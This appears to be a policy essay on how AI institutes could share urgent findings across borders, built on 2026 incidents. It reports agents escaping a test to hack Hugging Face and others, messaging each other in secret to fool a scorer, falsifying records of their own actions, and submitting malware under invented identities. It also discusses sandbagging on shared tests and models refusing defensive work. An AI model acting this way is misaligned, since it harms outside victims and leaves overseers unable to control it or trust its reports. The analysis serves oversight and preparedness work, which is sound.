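OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks, according to the technical report that the company published on 26 August. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the evaluation that later caused the break-in, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of part of the research infrastructure. The responders took that part offline, told the software's maker the next day, and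 restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the agents had built themselves a message board.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, while following up a new alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Its investigators had also come across the storage account that held the files and the name of an OpenAI server. Nine days after the break-in began, the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

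By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, which cites Reuters. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as writing that the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated. There are few such developers, so with a list of their emergency contacts, Hugging Face could have sent them all the name of the storage account on the first day and asked whether anyone recognised it.

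Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, that the agents had also hacked a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company.

OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, two research organisations and the affected companies, but no government AI institute. Someone may still have called CAISI, but if so, OpenAI didn't think the call was worth including.

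Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's models, because of their safeguards, refused much of the work Hugging Face needed to fight the attack, so its team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. B's specialists could meet the same refusals when they ask a model to help them read A's attack logs, so they should find out beforehand which models will do it.

### An hour to stop, a week to publish

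UK AISI reacted much faster once it noticed a problem. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and the team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's work within minutes. The institute says it stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had started three days earlier, and nobody had been watching the evaluation as it ran.

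In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for the code. A human maintainer rejected it, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they had not escaped, unlike OpenAI's.

The models misbehaved in 10 of the 122 runs overall, but the rate differed widely between them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. An institute whose country uses only one of these models would need the separate figures.

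At least one outsider spotted the malicious code while the agent was still working. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces a timeline from the AI Security Institute's technical report in which a member of the public warns that the code contains malware. The institute nevertheless attributes the discovery to its own monitoring. Because the agent was using false identities, a stranger was unlikely to guess that the code came from a British government test.

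Before publishing, UK AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify users. It also contacted other affected people. Its public account doesn't mention CAISI or any foreign institute. The only evidence that it told CAISI is a reader's comment below *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). The comment summarises the technical report and says UK AISI "promptly" brought in CAISI, GitHub, the developers, the National Cyber Security Centre and the British government's cyber coordination centre. UK AISI therefore probably told CAISI, but "promptly" could mean within an hour or within several days. The comment doesn't name any of the Network's other eight members.

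| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or unsanctioned activity began | 11 July | 25 July |
| Organisation running the test realised | 20 July | 28 July |
| First public statement | 21 July | 4 August |
| Technical report | 26 August | 4 August |
| Authorities reportedly told | The FBI, by Hugging Face | British cyber security bodies and CAISI |
| AI institutes named as informed | None in OpenAI's account of its initial response | CAISI, in a reader's summary |

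OpenAI told the public within a day of making the connection but took another five weeks to publish a full account. Early in August it revealed new details in a talk at a security conference, without the usual blog post or written report, according to Fortune. A foreign institute would have had only the talk to rely on. UK AISI waited a week and then published a summary and a technical report together. The security writer Bruce Schneier points out that UK AISI's report includes the exact prompt, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not provided for their own incidents, so other institutes could judge for themselves what the agents had permission to do. Schneier thought the models had found loopholes in the rules and hadn't broken them.

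### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI admitted outside researchers on 29 July, nine days after linking its agents to the break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

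From this material, they could learn facts that no outsider could have learned from the damage at Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and had started looking for ways to fool the scorer.

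The repeat visits were useful. After the first, METR asked how OpenAI had compiled the datasets. After the second, it complained of gaps, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a joint project, when it was actually part of an agent's name. A foreign institute that had received only the messages might have made the same mistake and warned its government about a plan in several phases.

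METR found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, and these agents had an unusual motive, because they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts. But if 7% of A's logs had the same problem and B picked ten at random, there would be about a 52% chance that at least one was partly false (1 − 0.93^10). B should therefore ask A for records that the agent couldn't reach, such as network traffic.

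Cooperation between agents also complicates the statistics. Most calculations of success rates treat runs as independent, but OpenAI's agents shared discoveries, and in UK AISI's test one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Six successes in ten runs are much weaker evidence if five of them relied on what the first successful run discovered. A should therefore tell B whether its runs could have influenced each other.

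OpenAI limited the investigation, excluding the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on its own systems, and the company's response. Fortune reports that METR could look only at the period from 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than a hundred. METR states that these cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions other than what it notes in the report.

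METR acknowledges two other weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR also didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, which it says affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. Air accident investigators don't face this pressure because they don't depend on airlines to invite them back, but a national institute that depends on companies' goodwill would.

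UK AISI and Anthropic used a more flexible arrangement to study Mythos 5's behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that a few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted copies. Each organisation published its own analysis. Institutes A and B could adopt these two tiers almost unchanged, with B's two specialists reading the full transcripts and its cyber security agency reading the redacted copies.

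UK AISI has also been sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. In early August the two organisations were still discussing the review's scope. If they had already had a standard agreement in place, METR could have started that week.

The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent investigations to cover the models and safeguards, the agents' reasoning, any deception, and the root causes in training. METR accepts that such investigations could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower initial ones could supply the basic facts sooner. The most useful first report for B would come within a day and cover only the model, its safeguards, what it had done and whether it had stopped.

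### Personal contact, procedure and gaps

OpenAI and Hugging Face shared technical evidence successfully. Both had kept detailed records, and the matching credentials and account name connected the two cases on the day they compared them. But they compared them because OpenAI's staff happened to find something worth asking about. No procedure required either company to exchange such evidence when Hugging Face first announced the break-in.

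Inconsistent descriptions of the incidents were a smaller problem but could have caused trouble in an emergency. The phrase "agents escaped during a test" describes OpenAI's case but not UK AISI's. The "second company" in early reports was a customer of Modal, and Modal says its own platform was never compromised. The AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* dates the British incident from 26 July, while UK AISI dates it from 25 July. UK AISI also has its own reference number for it, so an official comparing the two records would have to work out that they describe the same incident.

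UK AISI's internal procedure worked well on 28 July because staff could stop the runs without a long debate. OpenAI's responders also had a procedure, but on 27 June it let them continue. Organisations coordinated with each other almost entirely through direct contact. Delangue thanked OpenAI's team for 24 hours of close work, and UK AISI dealt directly with GitHub and the developers. Such contact is quick, but it leaves out anyone without an existing relationship, which in the British case may have included eight of the Network's ten members.

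In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026), a security researcher at Microsoft, compares the behaviour of OpenAI's agents with that of people in disasters. When the usual channels fail, people improvise with whatever channels are left. They often correct false rumours quickly, but only if they can check the claims. Simon stresses that a group can coordinate well and still be wrong about the facts, as the agents were about their scorer. Institutes that improvise in a crisis could make the same mistake by quickly spreading an unchecked warning through friendly contacts.

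Simon also mentions helping to build a procedure, developed by experts through structured consensus, for two countries to coordinate their use of social media during a shared disaster. AI organisations have so far mostly worked on their own procedures. OpenAI is centralising its incident response, and UK AISI has tightened its controls on testing. NIST, in undated workshop slides, says that it and CAISI plan guidance on responding to AI misuse and malfunctions, and lists at least five existing resources, including one from Japan's institute. Any of these may help the organisation that adopts it, but none becomes a common standard until others agree to use it. OpenAI's rules, for example, can't oblige anyone in Tokyo or Ottawa to act on a call from OpenAI's staff.

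Legal arrangements affected what was disclosed more than whether anything was disclosed. Companies and investigators negotiated terms case by case, and OpenAI's lawyers took part in its response from early on. Official demands came later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August. Neither that subpoena nor the reporting laws in force would have given a foreign institute the facts within 48 hours.

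### The September call

Governments responded to this summer of incidents with two joint statements. The first came out on 22 September, when leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for tighter control of advanced AI. They noted that capable systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, sets out what they asked for:

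- Companies should test models before release, as a legal requirement, and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expert evaluations.
- Members of the United Nations should consider a new body to set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI crosses agreed thresholds.

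Signatories included the leaders of Canada, Germany, Australia, Singapore, Norway and the Netherlands. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign, so the two institutes with the most access to new models belong to non-signatory governments. The statement is also an appeal that doesn't commit its signatories to a particular system, so B could not use it to request A's logs.

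### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, a different group of governments and nine companies signed a more specific text, which the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces in full. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. OpenAI and Hugging Face signed the same promises four months after the break-in. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign.

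Only the wording reveals how much each promise is worth:

| Subject | What the signatories wrote | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluating models and managing risk | They are "committed to establishing" one that builds on existing frameworks | A firm aim, with no date and nobody assigned to write it |
| Standardised publication | They "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" | Firm, but the format and the meaning of "non-sensitive" are open |
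| Shared public repository | They will create one, which "could encompass" test protocols, tools and results | Firm about having one, open about its contents |
| Early warning and rapid alerts | They are "committed to" early warning systems, and call rapid alerts "essential" | A general commitment, with nobody assigned to run the alerts |
| Incident classification | They "recognize the value" of aligning on it | No commitment |
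| A cooperation mechanism for incidents | They recognise the value of "exploring whether" one would help | Weaker than a promise to explore |

The promises are vaguest about what B would need within 48 hours and firmest about less urgent work, such as publishing results and building a repository. A standard format would still help B read A's finding, but A could call the whole finding sensitive and publish nothing.

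The signatories want to share timely information about serious incidents and also about "material precursor signals of serious harm", a phrase that improves on the reporting laws. It would cover A's test result, although nobody has been hurt, and the takeover that OpenAI's responders discovered on 5 July, six days before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, the signatories haven't made reporting such signals a duty.

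Developers also commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Their promise to support independent evaluators is weaker. It applies "where appropriate" and must be consistent with existing arrangements, so a company could sign without giving any institute more access than before.

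The declaration names the Network as a body that can help make results more comparable, but only four of the ten Network members signed it: Canada, France, Japan and the UK. Australia, the EU, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States did not, although two EU countries, Finland and the Netherlands, did. Canada is the only Network member that signed both the declaration and the September call. If A were in Britain and B in Singapore, B's government would have made none of these promises.

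The signatories set no deadlines, which makes progress hard to measure. The clearest related steps since then are Burnham's offer of UK AISI's expertise to other countries and the international standards the institute is preparing. Those standards could become the common framework the signatories promised, but Britain hasn't made them binding. The Network's July guidance would be a good starting point for the standardised format, because the six members that didn't sign the declaration have already agreed to it.

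## Should the rules be agreed before an emergency?

The signatories of the Paris Declaration could choose its missing deadlines and contacts now, or wait until an emergency shows them what they need. The argument for choosing now has five premises:

1. Some AI emergencies will leave governments days or less to respond.
2. They will cross borders.
3. Common methods and permissions take months to negotiate.
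4. Arrangements made in advance will still fit the event.
5. Their benefits exceed their costs.

### Testing the premises

There is good evidence that emergencies can leave little time to act. GPT-6.2 Astra needed as little as 5 hours 18 minutes to break into UK AISI's hardest test network, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about three days. But some emergencies leave little time only because people didn't act on earlier warnings. OpenAI staff had noticed an agent getting online without permission more than six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

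Some responses to a cross-border cyberattack don't need foreign help. WannaCry, malicious software that locked people's files in May 2017, reached about 150 countries within days and disrupted hospitals in England, but a hospital can disconnect an infected machine on its own. Institute B depends on Institute A only when A knows something that B can't find out in time.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which senior officials talked through an invented crisis. In each one, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members responding to a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the government. The officials needed international cooperation, but the negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. They also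 spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold.

METR's admission to OpenAI and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 took days rather than months, but even those were too slow for B. New institutions take far longer, though Just Security overstates the delay by citing a decade-long ratification of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's statute took effect in July 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency.

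The case for agreeing rules in advance is weakest in assuming that they will still fit the emergency. Halfway through the European exercises, a competitor released an open-weight model as capable as FlowGPT, with few safeguards. Until then, officials could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer. That was no longer enough once criminals could download the other model, because nobody could recall the copies. A government whose only plan was to make developers restrict their models would have had no way to deal with those copies. July's real incidents were also hard to plan for. In one, UK AISI was running the agents that attacked outsiders, although it is the kind of body that should send the warnings.

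A telephone number, a handling label and permission to send a one-page finding would have been useful in all of these cases, while a particular test or danger score might well have been useless. The argument for early agreement is therefore strong for who talks to whom and what they may send, but much weaker for tests and danger levels.

The officials in the exercises did want agreed thresholds for escalation. These can work if crossing them has only minor consequences. A threshold has to be right if crossing it takes a product off the market, but it can be crude if it only starts a conference call, because a mistake then wastes only an hour.

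Whether the benefits exceed the costs depends on the arrangement. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. For a rough version, let p be the yearly chance of an emergency in which the arrangement helps, D the damage, r the share of the damage it prevents and C its yearly cost. It is worth having if:

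p × D × r > C

If each of the Network's ten members assigns three people to the work, at £150,000 a person, C is £4.5 million. If p is 5% and r is 10%, the arrangement pays for itself when a typical emergency would do more than £900 million of damage. These inputs are guesses, but the result is close to the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic incident in California's law. The formula leaves out one serious disadvantage, the possible loss of developers' goodwill.

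### Freezing, gaming and shared blind spots

Evaluation is a young science, so a standard written now may preserve its mistakes. The standard may also be out of date before anyone uses it. According to the Paris Peace Forum (2026), one measure of AI's cyber capability was doubling every 4.7 months in early 2026, compared with an estimate of eight months in late 2025. At the faster rate, that measure would grow almost sixfold in a year and about 34-fold in two.

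Institutes can limit this problem by giving each threshold an expiry date, perhaps a year away, and keeping the parts that change slowly, such as the report form, separate. They also need to learn from incidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) recommends developing "red lines", or limits on unacceptable AI risks, together with incident monitoring, so that real incidents provide evidence for changing the limits.

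Another worry is that a shared test gives developers a single target to train against. A developer may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, so it could train its model to refuse or fail the shared tasks while leaving the underlying ability intact. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 shared hacking puzzles but 45 of 100 equally hard ones that institute B has kept private. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, so B should suspect that the shared score is too low.

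The danger of gaming is a good reason not to rely on one common set of questions. Institutes can instead share the scoring rule, the settings and a few examples, while each writes its own private questions. This costs more, and smaller institutes may not have the staff. The danger of gaming doesn't apply to common log formats or contact lists.

Institutes that use identical methods can also all miss the same thing, and shared software bugs are only one cause. UK AISI's hardest network had no active defenders. If the other nine members copied it exactly, all ten would probably get consistent results, but none would know how the model performs against people trying to stop it. At least one institute should vary the test, for example by adding a team of defenders.

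Report forms can have gaps too. Before July 2026, few people would have thought to include an entry for whether separate runs had influenced each other. A blank field for anything unusual would be easy to add.

### False alarms and broken promises

A faster warning channel also spreads mistakes faster. If METR's early misreading of "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages had gone out as a warning, ten governments could have repeated it within an hour. Mengesha warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards.

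How sure B needs to be depends on what it intends to do. If a response costs c and would prevent damage d when the warning is true, B should act when the chance that the warning is true is above c/d. A private warning to hospitals might cost £2 million in extra shifts and prevent £50 million of damage, so B should send it if the chance is above 4%. Forcing a product off the market might cost £400 million and prevent £800 million, which requires better than even odds. (All four figures are invented.)

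Ten governments acting on the same mistaken finding would waste a tolerable £20 million between them if they sent private warnings, but £4 billion if they all blocked the product. An advance agreement should therefore prescribe only mild responses to an unconfirmed finding, and require A to send any correction to everyone who received the warning. Officials in the European exercises also found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence.

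Governments may ignore what they agreed once they are under pressure. In September 2026 the White House interrupted UK AISI's access to new American models, despite the 2024 agreement to share access. Mengesha accepts that nothing can guarantee compliance without enforcement, but argues that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later. This is true only if each government keeps a plan of its own. If a government relies completely on a promise that another breaks, it may be worse off than if it had prepared alone.

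Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about agreement in advance. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, they argue that rapid progress on global AI rules may become possible only after a crisis. The financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, led to the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks. They attribute that success to four conditions: the harm hit the major powers alike, capable institutions already existed, people agreed on what had gone wrong, and authority was concentrated. COVID-19 was just as urgent, but governments disputed the facts, blamed each other and competed for vaccines.

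The paper is still a poor argument for waiting, because its successful cases relied on institutions and expertise that already existed. Having a draft ready before it is needed also helps. An American-led plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases covered by the treaty on the ozone layer, was ready years before countries adopted it in Kigali in 2016.

The four conditions also suggest when A will keep its promises. A's government has little reason to hide a finding that a model threatens hospitals everywhere, but if the finding embarrasses a company it has funded, B should expect delay. Officials in the European exercises faced this choice, because acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting their own failure.

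### Working with China

The Network has no Chinese member, so it could miss much of the risk. The gap is smallest for Chinese models already on sale or open for anyone to download, because other countries can test them without China's help, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. The Network can't easily see unreleased Chinese models, incidents inside China or the findings of Chinese testers. Chinese hospitals also might not receive A's warning.

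The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) suggests that countries begin by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and only gradually explore mutual recognition of results. It also proposes specialist contact points across borders, with agreed criteria for escalation and deadlines for responding. Researchers from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Cambridge led the work.

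The contributors assessed 24 countries, including China and the United States, from public information, so secret arrangements wouldn't appear in the figures. About two-thirds of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks. Fewer than 30%, or seven countries at most, had such arrangements for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. The contributors also say they don't speak for any country, so their proposal isn't an offer from the Chinese government.

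Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four dangers of cooperating with a rival. Joint safety research could make AI in general more capable, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a way into jointly built software. They conclude that shared protocols and methods for verifying promises about AI may be especially suitable for cooperation. Tests of whether a model can help make weapons are riskier because the questions can reveal sensitive information.

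The two proposals complement each other. Chinese and Western institutes could repeat the Network's 2024 pilot together. The pilot used only public questions and a downloadable model, so neither side would have to reveal anything secret. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a Cold War precedent, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Bucknall and colleagues credit it with helping arms control agreements.

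Researchers from both sides already meet. Singapore's first scientific exchange on AI safety, in April 2025, brought together people from UK AISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A second exchange, in May 2026, led to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Emergency contact could develop separately from joint tests. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* finds common ground between American and Chinese rules on reporting incidents and proposes a reporting window of about 72 hours. A report at the end of that window would reach B a day too late, so a direct line between institutes would be more useful.

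Mutual recognition is a distant prospect. Wilkinson and colleagues think that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies through international agreements. But joint evaluations alone would make each side's warnings easier for the other to understand.

### Four designs

Mengesha's registry and the crisis mandates from Wilkinson and colleagues are two of the more developed proposals for preparing in advance. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) adds measures for severe cross-border incidents. All three proposals include joint exercises, which can also be adopted on their own. The costs below are rough estimates.

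| Design | Who acts | What it costs | What failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of "if-then" plans (Mengesha) | A public authority runs it; developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies file plans | A small review staff, and some weeks of work for each filer | B has to guess what everyone else will do |
| Crisis mandates (Wilkinson and colleagues) | National governments give their institutes a formal role in emergencies | Legislation, staff on call, and perhaps some of the developers' goodwill | An institute sees the danger but can't set a response in motion |
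| Cross-border incident measures (Microsoft) | Governments, jointly | A duty rota, secure channels and time to agree on a form | A's warning reaches the wrong person, or B can't interpret it |
| Joint exercises | Institutes, ministries and developers | A few days a year of senior people's time | A plan works on paper but not on a Saturday night |

In Mengesha's design, an independent panel writes the scenarios and the public authority compares the plans people file. If A's plan assumes that B's government will warn B's hospitals, while B's plan assumes that the developer will, the authority could spot the gap months before anyone is in danger. Organisations with good plans might get public computing power or lighter regulation, and could forfeit a bond if they failed to act when they had said they would.

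The bonds and lighter regulation would probably need new laws, but a basic version needs only scenarios, organisations willing to file plans, a reviewer and regular exercises. Mengesha admits that organisations might file detailed plans they can't or won't carry out, and that others might treat filing a plan as enough preparation.

Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers that take effect automatically when a defined trigger occurs. The authorities could then demand data quickly, restrict an AI system temporarily and activate international channels, subject to judicial limits. They also suggest that the Network host rapid-response teams, starting with countries that already trust each other. Just Security also proposes a standing rapid-response network among the existing institutes.

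If a crisis mandate let a non-regulator like UK AISI shut down a developer's product, the developer's lawyers would be more guarded about what the company reported to the institute. Governments could avoid this by letting the institute declare that the trigger has occurred and leaving a minister or regulator to use the powers.

Microsoft's proposed measures would help B most at the lowest cost. They include common fields for incident reports, a national point of contact in each country, and secure channels that build on existing ones. Microsoft also wants governments to recognise each other's credible assessments where the requirements and methods are equivalent. As a developer, it would save money if fewer governments repeated the same tests, but requiring equivalence is sensible because an institute should know that another institute's methods are equivalent to its own before relying on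 the results.

### What exercises have tested so far

Governments, think tanks and companies have held several AI crisis exercises, mostly within one country. The US cyber security agency CISA used its first exercise to examine how agencies, companies and international participants shared information. SecurityWeek reported that CISA would put the lessons into a playbook and then test it in a second exercise. Institutes could do the same, and use the second exercise to check whether participants learned from the first.

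Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran a "robot insurgency" scenario as a simulated meeting of the US National Security Council's principals. The participants wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan before the crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a harder simulation, in which the intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company was ambiguous. B might also face ambiguous intelligence, so an exercise should sometimes include a false or incomplete report.

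Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* that leading AI companies have also been preparing for a catastrophe, by holding war games about the political reaction. These exercises don't show whether anyone at a company would answer a call from a foreign institute.

The G7 group of rich democracies may soon provide a better test. Japan's finance minister said on 16 October that the group intended to hold table-top exercises on AI risks in finance, but officials hadn't set a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The communiqué, as quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, mentions only discussions on strengthening collective preparedness. Five of the Network's members are G7 countries, and the EU takes part in G7 meetings, so finance ministries could invite their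 AI institutes at little extra cost.

Officials in the European exercises played ministers, so they didn't have to interpret another institute's evaluation log. The Network's joint tests used real logs but had no emergency deadline. An exercise for A and B should use both a real log and an emergency deadline. On a Friday evening, A would send B the log of a harmless agent, along with a finding with one deliberate mistake. B would have until Sunday evening to write a paragraph for its minister. Observers would record how long B took to reply and to open the log, whether it caught the mistake, and whether its paragraph matched what A meant.

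### Which steps need the least agreement

Institutes don't have to wait for the hardest agreements before making the easy ones. In rough order, from the least agreement to the most, they and their governments could:

1. Prepare alone. Each institute writes a one-page template for urgent findings, puts someone on call and decides who can approve a release at the weekend.
2. Work in pairs. A and B exchange telephone numbers and a harmless log, then run a 48-hour exercise. Their managers can probably approve this.
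3. Ask developers for consent. Each institute negotiates a limited right to warn others, one contract at a time. A company may refuse, but no other government has to agree.
4. Adopt a few common rules in the Network, such as the first page of a report, handling labels and a first answer within a day. Members can opt out of particular parts in writing.
5. Give institutes a crisis mandate. This needs no foreign consent, but new emergency powers may require a vote in parliament.
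6. Open a voluntary registry of response plans. Developers, infrastructure operators and several governments would have to reveal how they intend to act.
7. Sign standing agreements on confidential and classified findings, which would bind governments as well as their institutes.
8. Run joint evaluations with Chinese institutes, starting with public questions and downloadable models. The work is technically easy, but rival governments have to permit it.
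9. Agree on common danger thresholds and mutual recognition. Each government would then have to accept another's judgement about how much risk its own people should bear.
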